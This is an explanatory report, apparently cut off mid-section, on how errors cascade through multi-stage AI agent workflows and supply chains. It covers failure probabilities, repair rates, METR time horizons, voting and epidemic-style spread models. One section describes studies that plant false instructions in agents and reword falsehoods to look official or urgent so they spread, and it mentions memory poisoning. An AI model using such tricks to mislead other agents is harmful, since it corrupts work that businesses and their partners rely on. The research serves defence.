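# Cascading errors in multi-stage AI agent workflows and supply chains, and how such systems can fail gracefully

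## What is a multi-stage agent workflow, and what is a cascading failure?

In a multi-stage agent workflow, several AI systems work in sequence, each starting from what the previous one produced. In a manufacturing company, one system might read incoming orders, a second might work out what materials they require, and a third might buy those materials. If the first system makes a mistake, the others can act on it, and the final harm may be far greater than the original mistake. Engineers call this a cascading failure, a term they used for power grids and computer networks long before they applied it to AI.

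### Agents and their errors

Each system is built around a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a vast quantity of text to predict which words come next. On its own, the model only produces text. It becomes an agent when somebody gives it a goal and tools (a mailbox, a stock database, a purchasing system) and lets it take actions by itself. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Gradient Institute in Australia, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call the software around the model "scaffolding". It turns the model's text into actions, feeds the results back to the model, and includes a memory that keeps information from one step to the next. Many agents run in a loop in which the model writes a plan, the scaffolding carries out an action and returns the result, and the model writes again. Reid and colleagues use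 words such as "plan" and "reason" for output that would count as planning or reasoning if a person had produced it, without implying human-like thought.

Conventional business software follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance. An agent can handle messages in forms that no programmer foresaw, but for the same reason no one can predict exactly what it will do with them. Part of this uncertainty comes from how a language model produces text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word or number), based on the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose a model reading orders for 1,200 units has a 98 per cent chance of writing "1,200" and a 2 per cent chance of writing "12,000". Over a thousand such orders, it would write the wrong number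 about twenty times, and a second run would get a different twenty or so wrong. A developer can set the software to always choose the most likely token, which removes most of the variation between runs, but the output will still be wrong whenever the wrong number is the most likely one.

The finished text normally doesn't show how likely the alternative was. A "12,000" that had a 2 per cent chance of appearing looks the same as one that had a 99 per cent chance.

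A hallucination is fluent output that is false, or that the evidence given to the model does not support. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia contradicts the world. A model that summarises a contract's 30-day payment term as 60 days contradicts the evidence it was given. Output can have either fault without the other. A faithful copy of an outdated price list is wrong about today's prices, while a model that replaces an old price with the current one from its training may be right about the world but unfaithful to the document. The difference matters in a workflow because a later agent often has no view of the world except what an earlier agent sent it.

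### Workflows, handoffs and supply chains

When a company divides a task among several agents, the arrangement is a workflow and each agent's part is a stage. A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another's input. Reid and colleagues use "LLM workflow" more narrowly, for a pipeline whose steps a programmer set in advance, and note that errors cascade through those pipelines too.

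Workflows need not be linear. Reid and colleagues describe one arrangement in which an orchestrator agent divides a task among specialist agents and combines their results, so a bad division affects every specialist. In another, each department runs its own permanent agent, and the agents contact one another when their work overlaps. For example, a human resources agent processing a new employee has to coordinate with an IT agent that provides computer access and a finance agent that sets up payroll.

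A handoff can go wrong even when the agents on both sides do their own jobs properly, because they may interpret the same message differently. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined power cut. An agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is within its technical limits but still too fragile for a full load. An agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to resume normal use. The surge in demand brings the substation down again.

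A supply chain is a sequence of firms that buy from one another, and each level is called a tier. A bicycle shop buys from a bicycle maker, the bicycle maker buys brake levers from a parts maker, and the parts maker buys aluminium blanks from a forge. Orders travel upstream, from the shop towards the forge, and goods travel downstream, and both take time. If the forge needs six weeks to deliver, the parts maker has to order before it knows how many levers it will sell, and a mistaken order is hard to cancel once the forge has bought the metal. Each firm also sees mainly its immediate customers' orders and not what the shops sell, which helps explain the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they travel upstream.

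Software engineers often call the earlier stages of a process "upstream". This would be confusing when agents handle orders, because an order passed to a later agent is also moving upstream in the supply chain. The rest of this report therefore uses "upstream" and "downstream" only for supply chains, and "earlier" and "later" for workflows.

### An invented example: the misread order

Suppose the same parts maker has handed its ordering to three agents. (The company, the forge and all the figures are invented.) A salesperson forwards an order for 1,200 brake levers, having copied the quantity from a spreadsheet as "1,200.0". The first agent drops the decimal point and records 12,000. The second subtracts the 300 blanks in stock to work out how many to buy. The third sends the purchase order to the forge, whose agent accepts it.

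| Agent | What it produces | Why the output passes a check of its form |
|---|---|---|
| First (reads messages) | A record of 12,000 brake levers for March | The product exists, the quantity is a positive whole number, the date lies ahead |
| Second (plans materials) | A requirement for 11,700 blanks | The subtraction is correct and the part code matches the product |
| Third (buys) | A purchase order for 11,700 blanks | The supplier is an approved one and the price is the agreed one |
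| Forge's agent | An acceptance, with bookings for aluminium and freight | The customer is known, the order is complete, the forge has capacity |

With the right quantity, the parts maker would have ordered 900 blanks. It has ordered 13 times as many, although the misreading was only tenfold, because its stock covers the same 300 in both cases. The second stage has made the error larger even though its arithmetic was correct.

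Only the first agent hallucinated, since its record contradicts the salesperson's message it was given. After the first handoff, 12,000 was the order quantity on file, and the other three agents were faithful to their inputs. Comparing any of those three agents' output with its input would therefore reveal no error.

If the first agent had written "about twelve hundred" in the quantity field, the workflow would have crashed with an error message, because the database accepts only whole numbers in that field. Somebody would have opened the salesperson's email and typed 1,200, and the fix would have taken perhaps an hour. The misread number instead causes a silent failure, a wrong result that raises no alarm because its form is valid. The workflow continues, and nobody may notice the error until the lorry arrives.

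Sometimes a workflow does report an error, but at a step far from the original fault. *What Are Cascading Failures?*, an explanatory page by the software vendor Arize, gives the example of an agent that reports it could not complete a transfer because the account is closed. The report may be true, but the fault occurred several steps earlier, when a lookup tool returned the wrong account. Investigating only the closed account will not fix the problem.

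### The fault and its spread

A cascading failure is a local error that spreads through dependent stages and does more harm there than where it began. The misread order is an example. A wrong number costs almost nothing to correct while it is only in the parts maker's own records, but it becomes expensive once a second company has relied on it to buy metal and reserve lorries.

Cascading failure has its own entry, ASI08, in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list that the software-security organisation OWASP published in December 2025. The post that launched the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), summarises the entry as "False signals cascaded through automated pipelines with escalating impact". Neighbouring entries cover ways for a fault to get in, such as the poisoning of an agent's memory (ASI06) and forged messages between agents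 (ASI07). *Cascading Failures*, a training course by the security company Snyk, distinguishes ASI08 by how the fault then spreads, whether it began as a hallucinated decision, a malicious prompt or a corrupted response from a tool.

The parts maker needs to ask why the first agent wrote 12,000 and, separately, why nothing between that record and the forge stopped the error. A better model might prevent the first failure without fixing the second. An attacker who planted the false number on purpose would have set off the same sequence of orders and bookings.

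The list is more useful for defining cascading failures than for showing how often they happen. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks are not theoretical, and they name an incident for six of them, but not for ASI08. An accompanying OWASP document on threats, *Agentic AI* (2025), uses a narrower term, "cascading hallucination", for cases in which the initial fault is false information that an agent generated itself. In its example, an agent misjudges an anomaly in a financial transaction as legitimate, and other agents then validate the judgement and act on it. The same can happen inside a single agent if it stores a false statement in its memory and later retrieves it as a fact.

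Cascading failures also happen in software without AI. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large computer services, defines a cascading failure as one that grows over time through positive feedback. In its example, several identical servers share the work of a service. When one fails from overload, the others take on its share and become more likely to fail too, until eventually the whole service is down. Adversa AI, another security vendor, makes older systems sound safer than they are when it says that an error in traditional software, unlike one in agents, typically stays local because a crashed component is cut off from the rest. Google's example still differs from the misread order, because the servers stop working and people notice, whereas every component that handles the misread order keeps working. The misread order also needs no feedback, since the error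 only moves forward.

The two kinds of cascade can also trigger each other. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts describes a scenario in which a small coordination flaw makes a group of agents repeatedly plan and hand over the same ambiguous subtasks. The extra traffic strains the system until parts of it fail. These failures lead to hallucinated outputs, which later agents accept as true. The false outputs look like normal work, so they are harder to spot than the original overload, which an engineer could see on a monitor.

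### Uneven competence as a starting point

Reid and colleagues explain the first fault, and why it surprises people, by the "spiky" abilities of language models, which are very high on some tasks and very low on others in a pattern that does not match human ability. A manager who sees an employee do difficult analysis well can reasonably assume that the employee can read a chart, but the same assumption about an agent is unsafe. Reid and colleagues use "spiky" to mean consistent peaks and troughs. They list random variation between attempts, sensitivity to small changes of wording, and the loss of earlier instructions in long tasks as separate weaknesses. Running a task twice may expose a random slip, but if the task falls in a trough, the second run may well repeat the first mistake.

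Their own example is also an invented supply chain, inside one manufacturing company. A forecasting agent analyses seasonal trends and market indicators expertly, then misreads a bar chart and takes 10.5K units for 105K. A procurement agent places rush orders for materials at premium prices. A production agent moves workers from other product lines and books overtime, and a logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouse space across three states. The production agent receives both the forecast and a confirmation that the materials are on their way. Both come from the same misread chart, though to that agent they look like two pieces of evidence for high demand.

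The account depends on the claim that later agents typically accept a flawed input that a human colleague might have queried. This is the weaker half of the argument. An agent that can see past orders could in principle object to a tenfold jump, and Reid and colleagues themselves point out that several agents voting on a decision can correct one another's errors. Which tasks fall in a trough also changes with the model, so they want any agent retested after an update. Their examples also stay within a single organisation that controls all of its agents, whereas the misread brake-lever order passes from the parts maker to a separate firm, the forge, and the parts maker has no say over how the forge's agent checks what it receives.

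Graceful degradation means that when something goes wrong, the system loses speed, scope or quality in planned steps and avoids serious harm. At the parts maker, an unusually large order could wait a day for a person to check it while ordinary orders go out.

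## How does the chance of failure grow with the number of steps?

A single error at the first of four stages was enough to spoil the parts maker's order. A longer workflow has more places for an error, and we can use simple arithmetic to calculate how quickly the risk grows.

If each step in a workflow succeeds with probability p, then by the product rule all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. When each step is right 95 per cent of the time, a 10-step workflow succeeds about 60 per cent of the time and a 20-step workflow about 36 per cent. A manager who has tested only a single agent with that success rate may not expect a 20-step workflow of such agents to fail on most orders.

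Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the rule around to find how many steps a model can complete before its success rate falls below a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A workflow has about an even chance of success at 14 steps if each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, at 69 steps if each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and at 693 if each succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent therefore makes the feasible workflow ten times as long, though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. Requiring a higher chance of overall success shortens the feasible workflow. For a 20-step workflow to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each step can fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

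The rule assumes that errors occur independently and at the same rate at each step, that any error ruins the result, and that no later step repairs it. Real workflows break all of these assumptions to some degree. For example, a misspelt street name rarely ruins a delivery. Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose one order in 20 arrives as a blurred scan, and every agent fails on the blurred orders and on no others. Each agent is then 95 per cent accurate, and so is the whole workflow, however many stages it has. Clustering makes this workflow more accurate than the rule predicts, but it also means that agents checking one another's work will miss the same errors, a problem discussed in a later section.

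### What repair changes

The assumption about repair makes the biggest difference. Suppose the work is always either correct or wrong. At each step, correct work goes wrong with probability e, and an agent repairs wrong work with probability r. If c is the chance that the work is correct now, the chance after the next step is c(1 − e) + (1 − c)r, because the work either was correct and stayed so, or was wrong and got repaired.

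This chance stops changing once errors and repairs balance, which happens when c equals r/(e + r). Each step shrinks the remaining distance to that level by a factor of 1 − e − r. If the work starts out correct, the chance that it is correct after n steps is therefore

r/(e + r) + (e/(e + r)) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

When r is zero, this reduces to the product rule. The table shows results for a 5 per cent error rate per step and different rates of repair.

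| Steps | No repair | 5% repair per step | 30% repair per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| 10 | 60% | 67% | 86% |
| 20 | 36% | 56% | 86% |
| 50 | 8% | 50% | 86% |

If each step has a 30 per cent chance of repairing an earlier error, the workflow's chance of success settles near 86 per cent, however many steps follow. Halving the error rate or doubling the repair rate would raise that level to 92 per cent, because it depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Repair can therefore matter as much as accuracy. Without repair, halving the error rate only delays the decline, and the chance of success still falls to 36 per cent, at step 40 instead of step 20.

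The 86 per cent is the chance that the work is correct at the end. The chance that it was correct at all 20 steps is still 36 per cent. If an agent sends a purchase order halfway through, correcting the company's record at step 15 doesn't return the metal, so an error has to be repaired before any step that can't be undone. The repair rate also differs between errors. It is high for a crash but was close to zero for the misread order after the first handoff.

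### Do agents have a half-life?

The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) compared agents' success on a set of tasks, mostly in software, with the time people needed for the same work. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

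Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time could explain these results. An agent would then have a half-life. If it succeeded on half of one-hour tasks, it would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. Under this model, the 80% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

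Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20 per cent of those that took 12 hours, whereas a constant failure rate would have left them with about 6 per cent at 12 hours. This may be because people repair more of their errors, but Ord pointed out that the human curve mixes people of different ability, which can produce the same shape without any repair.

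By February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord no longer assumed a constant failure rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, k, describes how the failure rate changes over time. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models and came to 0.37 for people. If the rate does fall, agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones.

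That conclusion may mistake a difference between tasks for a change within them. Suppose half of the parts maker's orders are tidy and go wrong 1 per cent of the time at each step, while the other half are messy and go wrong 9 per cent of the time. At the first step, 5 per cent of all orders fail. By step 20 most of the messy orders have already failed, and only 2.3 per cent of the remaining orders fail at that step. The failure rate appears to have halved, even though it hasn't changed for any single order.

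In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that this problem affects METR's curves in general. Unless such a curve is unusually steep, it could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, or even a rising one. Running each task several times can reveal differences that a single run cannot. Suppose a model succeeds on half of all tasks of a certain length. If it has an even chance on every task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25 per cent of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, both runs will succeed 50 per cent of the time.

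Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly fell within individual tasks. The rate seemed to rise for the five strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the apparent rise depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks on which people had actually been timed. The calculation rests on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, though Zhao checked the proofs and results. The analysis is a reason to doubt that the failure rate falls, but it does not prove that the rate rises.

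In the same preprint, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous, with the model either always succeeding or always failing on the task. Independent runs would have given about 60 per cent. Rerunning a failed task is therefore a weak remedy.

### Errors that feed on earlier errors

To test whether agents get worse as they work, researchers have to make the same task longer. Sinha and colleagues used a task that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that matched five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50 per cent by turn 15. At a constant error rate of 1 per cent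 per turn, it would not have fallen that low until turn 69.

Part of the decline came from length alone, because models use long inputs less reliably than short ones. To isolate the rest, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so a model was not penalized for starting from a wrong total. Models got that addition wrong more often when the record contained more errors.

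Mistakes in the record of earlier turns make a model more likely to make further mistakes, an effect called self-conditioning. Another mistake is a likely continuation of text that already contains many. Making the models larger didn't help. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was clean, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy.

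Thinking models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, did much better. Qwen3 models in this mode were as accurate at turn 100 when the record of earlier turns was full of wrong answers as when it had none. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Deleting old turns also helped the models that did not think first. Asking models to recheck their earlier work gave mixed results, because some ran out of space for text and others made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

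Thinking also increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the product rule, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 additions. Most business steps are harder than looking up a number and adding it, so a purchasing agent would probably make errors more often.

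Thinking protects a model less well when it has to read the flawed work. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 thinking models difficult problems with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Most of the wrong solutions came from other models, so the test resembles a handoff between agents. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of the small model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52 to 18 per cent after it read a single wrong solution. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers tested only on mathematics, lost at most about six percentage points on any set, and sometimes nothing.

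Even when the open models that Cheng and colleagues tested were told that the earlier solution in the prompt was wrong, they still did markedly worse on most of the benchmarks than they did without that solution. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous answer, and its accuracy declined from round to round. When the same model produced independent answers and the researchers took the most common one, accuracy rose. A company that asks an agent to reconsider a task may therefore get better results by hiding the first attempt.

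Newer models have improved, but their own earlier errors still affect them. In a small comparison on spatial puzzles, with 50 attempts at each, *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's success on a puzzle with a clean history barely predicted its success after two wrong turns of its own (rank correlation 0.13). The correlation was 0.52 for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, so more of its original ability carried over, though far from all of it. A model can also fail without earlier errors in its history. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) inserted blocks of text while a model kept a simple count, and the text damaged the count far more than the work within each step. This is a reason for an agent that tracks how many blanks are on order to keep the number in a database rather than in the conversation.

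### A million steps without an error

One way to keep a model's history from misleading it is to withhold that history, as *LEAD* (2026) describes for two puzzles. At each step, the model sees only the current position and returns one move and the resulting position. It has no earlier errors to imitate, but it also has less chance of noticing that the position it received is already wrong. In the two-state model, withholding the history lowers the error rate but may also lower the repair rate, so a very long task needs an error rate close to zero.

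Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, held a vote at every step, which kept the error rate low enough to finish the task without a mistake. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 discs need 1,048,575. Earlier tests had found leading models reliable only up to five or six discs, or at most 63 moves.

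Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent, which received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. For each move, their system kept requesting answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. The chance that the right answer wins is easy to calculate in the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every vote for its opposite. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original contains k more right votes than wrong ones and the swapped version k more wrong votes than right ones, so the original is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. Every winning sequence has a losing partner of this kind, which means that these are also the odds of the right answer winning the vote. As a probability, that is

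1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If a model errs once in a thousand answers, the odds that a single answer is correct are 999 to 1. Requiring a two-vote lead before accepting an answer raises those odds to about a million to one, and a three-vote lead raises them to about a billion to one. Over the whole puzzle, relying on single answers would produce about a thousand errors. A two-vote lead would give a flawless solution about 35 per cent of the time, and a three-vote lead 99.9 per cent. Because each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

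After estimating the error rate on a sample of steps, Meyerson and colleagues set k to three and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model without a thinking mode. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This took at least three answers for every move, or more than three million in total. The votes also have to come after very small steps. If each agent made many moves before the vote, few of its answers would be entirely right, fewer still would match, and the number of answers needed to reach a clear lead would grow exponentially with the number of moves.

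Voting works only if wrong answers are scattered. If the right answer has a 40 per cent chance and a single wrong one has 60 per cent, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the right answer's chance of winning to 23 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues found a few moves on which the model erred unusually often, and one took 18 rounds of voting. They reduced such shared errors by discarding any answer that was very long or badly formatted, since these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. When they instead repaired the format and kept the answer, more shared errors got through.

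The puzzle is also a very favourable case, because its rules never change, the position contains everything an agent needs, and each move has one right answer under the strategy in the prompt, so votes can match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether agents could carry out a known plan, not whether they could find one. A purchasing agent, by contrast, has to decide how much metal to buy before anyone knows next month's demand. Two sensible answers may differ, and several copies of an agent may all misread "1,200.0" in the same way. Voting brought only marginal gains in the addition task of Sinha and colleagues, and it failed in the Beer Game, a simulated supply chain described in a later section.

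### How reliable are agents on long tasks in 2026?

Time horizons have grown quickly since Ord's first analysis, when the best model had a 50 per cent horizon of about an hour. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing METR's data file, reports a 50 per cent horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours). In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the published results also lag behind the newest systems because METR measures some models late and skips others.

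In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon would be between about 50 and 75 minutes. The real horizon could well be lower, since Ord noted that the model's result was strong at 50% but only average at 80%. The estimate also depends on how the analysis treats tasks of the same length that differ in difficulty. According to Zhao, Jonas Moss found that allowing for these differences changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

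Even an 80% success rate on each task is low for a workflow. If errors were independent, three such tasks in a row would all succeed only about half the time. A business that relies on an agent every day also needs it to succeed repeatedly. Zhao reports an estimate by Merlet Echavarría that for a model to have an even chance of succeeding four times out of four, the task must be about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time on a single attempt.

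There are no firm figures for the level of reliability that most companies would expect of an ordering system. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure horizons at 95 per cent success. At 99 per cent, the estimate depends mainly on the choice of curve. For an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99 per cent horizon of about nine minutes, while a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 implies about half a minute. METR's own type of curve gives a horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does, and Ord concludes that it is impossible to tell from the data which is right.

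Most of METR's work also measures a single agent on tasks that a computer can score. No task in the original set required an agent to interact with another agent, as Ord notes, so those horizons include no errors from handoffs between agents.

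## Do errors grow or die out as they pass from agent to agent?

When an error reaches a handoff, the receiving agent might correct it, pass it on unchanged or base further mistakes on it. The two-state model in the previous section reduced these outcomes to a repair rate. Experiments with chains and teams of language models give some idea of that rate in practice, but their results seem to conflict. Errors shrink as they pass through later agents in some experiments (attenuation) and grow in others (amplification).

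### A chain in which errors shrank

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of language models, half with two models and half with three. Each chain covered one of ten subjects, such as photosynthesis, black holes or the Roman Empire. The first model answered a prompt, and each later model received the same prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The models wrote text but took no actions, so they were agents only in a loose sense.

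To score an answer, the researchers split it into small factual claims and gave each claim two marks. For the first, a program turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used these to compare the claim with verified facts and known types of hallucination. The mark got worse the less the claim resembled any verified fact and the more it resembled a known type of hallucination. For the second, a language model judged whether the claim was correct, unsupported, invented, contradictory or inconsistent with its context. The hallucination score averaged the claims and combined the two marks into a number between 0 and 1, giving more weight to the first mark when the verified facts covered the answer well.

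A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that 40 per cent of the claims are false, because a true claim gets a poor mark if the list of facts omits it. Similarity of meaning is also a poor test of numbers, since an order for 1,200 levers reads almost the same as an order for 12,000.

In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, which is 64.4% of its original value. In the chains of two, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Factual accuracy, which measures agreement with the verified facts, also fell slightly in the chains of three, from 0.789 to 0.769.

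Jamshidi and colleagues explain the combination by following individual claims from one answer to the next. At each handoff, the next model corrected 35 per cent of the claims they tracked and weakened another 19 per cent, while 21 per cent stayed wrong and 7 per cent got worse. A further 11 per cent disappeared, and in about 4 per cent the next model distorted or removed something that had been right. Deleting a doubtful claim improves the hallucination score, but deletion can also remove useful information, such as the delivery date a purchasing agent needs to order on time.

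The correction rate of 35 per cent is close to the 30 per cent repair rate in the previous section's table, but the two are not strictly comparable because some of the claims the researchers tracked were correct.

Part of the improvement probably comes from the choice of models rather than the handoffs. Each model's average score matches the average for its position in the chain to six decimal places, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer, DeepSeek-V3 the second and LLaMA-3-70B the third. The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 is therefore also the difference between GPT-5.3's average score and LLaMA-3-70B's.

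A separate test of all six possible orders helps to distinguish the two explanations. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when it wrote first. Its factual accuracy was almost the same in both positions. Having two earlier answers to work from seems to have lowered GPT-5.3's score by about a fifth. This effect is smaller than the headline figure, but it is better evidence of attenuation.

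A single model that could retrieve documents before answering reached an accuracy of 0.815, higher than the chain of three or a single model working alone (0.792).

For a business, the most useful test would be to plant a known error in the first answer and track how far it passes along the chain. Jamshidi and colleagues' study design includes such tests and chains of five and seven agents, but they report no results for either. Their evidence of attenuation is limited to errors the models made on their own, over at most two handoffs.

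### A planted falsehood that reached almost every agent

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an error in teams of three or four agents. They tested six frameworks, software kits for connecting agents. In LangChain and MetaGPT, the agents work one after another. In CrewAI and LangGraph, a supervisor hands out the work and collects the results. In AutoGen and CAMEL, all the agents share one conversation.

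Before the work began, the researchers put a false but plausible notice about a change of data source into one agent's standing instructions. They counted an agent as adopting the notice if its output stated the claim or depended on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the notice in every run, and in LangChain an average of 89 per cent did. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the notice from spreading.

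This is a harsh test, because an agent is supposed to obey its standing instructions. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message. When they stated it plainly, it mostly died out, reaching the final result in fewer than 12 per cent of runs in nearly every combination of framework and task. The one clear exception was MetaGPT on multi-step calculations, at 47 per cent. When they reworded the claim to appear official or urgent, it reached the final result in 77 to 100 per cent of runs in five of the frameworks, and in 32 to 52 per cent in CrewAI.

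The same teams that dropped a bare falsehood therefore passed a well-presented one along to the end. An accidental error can look just as official, as the misread 12,000 did once it was in the order database.

### When does an error multiply?

To describe the spread, Xie and colleagues use a model that resembles those for epidemics. It follows one false claim through a team. For each agent i, sᵢ(t) is the probability that the agent relies on the claim in round t. Two rates determine what happens next:

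- β, the pass-on rate, is the chance that an agent relying on the claim gets one particular reader to adopt it in the next round.
- δ, the recovery rate, is the chance that an agent drops the claim between one round and the next, for example because it checks a source or corrects itself.

The probability in the next round is then

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The first part covers an agent that already relied on the claim and hasn't dropped it, and the rest covers an agent that adopts it now. The symbol ∏ means multiply over every agent j whose output agent i reads. Each of them fails to pass the claim on with probability 1 − βsⱼ, so the product is the chance that they all fail, and the square bracket is the chance that at least one succeeds. If β is 0.26, an agent that reads the output of one agent relying on the claim has a 26 per cent chance of adopting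 it in the next round. If it reads the output of three such agents, the chance is 59 per cent.

Just after an error appears, every sᵢ is small, which makes the equation much simpler. Hardly any agent has the claim yet, so 1 − sᵢ is close to 1. The square bracket is close to β times the sum of the sⱼ, because the terms we leave out multiply small numbers by one another. This gives

sᵢ(t + 1) ≈ (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + β Σⱼ sⱼ(t)

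If every agent in a team reads m others and all have the same probability s, those m probabilities sum to m × s. Each round then multiplies s by 1 − δ + βm, so the error grows if βm is greater than δ.

For less regular teams, a number called the spectral radius, ρ, takes the place of m. To find it, we write the connections as a square table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 everywhere else. The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of that table in absolute size. It also has a more intuitive meaning. If we count the routes that a message could take through the team, ρ is the factor by which the count grows, in the long run, with each additional handoff. The general condition for early growth is

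βρ > δ

Four agents that all read one another have a spectral radius of 3, because each can send messages to the other three. For an AutoGen team of this kind, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.26 and δ at 0.10. Multiplying β by the spectral radius gives 0.78, far above δ, so the error at first grows by a factor of 1.68 each round (1 + 0.78 − 0.10). By the end of the runs, 76 per cent of the agents had adopted the claim.

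In a strictly one-way chain of four agents, a message can make at most three handoffs, so the spectral radius is zero and the condition can never hold. The parts maker's workflow is still at risk, because the condition concerns only whether an error keeps multiplying as it circulates, and an error can travel the length of a one-way chain without circulating. Xie and colleagues fitted a pass-on rate of 0.92 to a one-way chain. At that rate, the probability that an error survives the three handoffs from the misread email to the forge is 0.92³, or 78 per cent.

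The researchers obtained the 0.92 figure by planting a random codeword and checking whether it appeared in later outputs. A codeword is neither true nor false, so the figure measures how reliably agents carry text forward, not how readily they accept a mistake. When the researchers fitted the model to their records of real attacks, the pass-on rate was 0.985 for LangChain and 0.593 for MetaGPT, although both run their agents in sequence.

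The rate β also varied with how the agents were connected in the codeword test, from 0.92 in the chain to 0.67 with a central agent and 0.37 when all the agents read one another. It should have stayed about the same if it described only the agents, so a company can't assume that a rate measured in one arrangement applies to another.

### Where the error enters, and how late someone acts

Xie and colleagues call the spread of a small error through a team "cascade amplification". Another weakness they identify is that the outcome depends on where the error enters. When they planted it with the supervisor in LangGraph, every agent adopted it, but when they planted it with a worker, only 9.7 per cent did. The figures for CrewAI were 100 and 15.9 per cent. A worker's error has to get past the supervisor before the other workers see it, while the supervisor's error goes straight to all of them.

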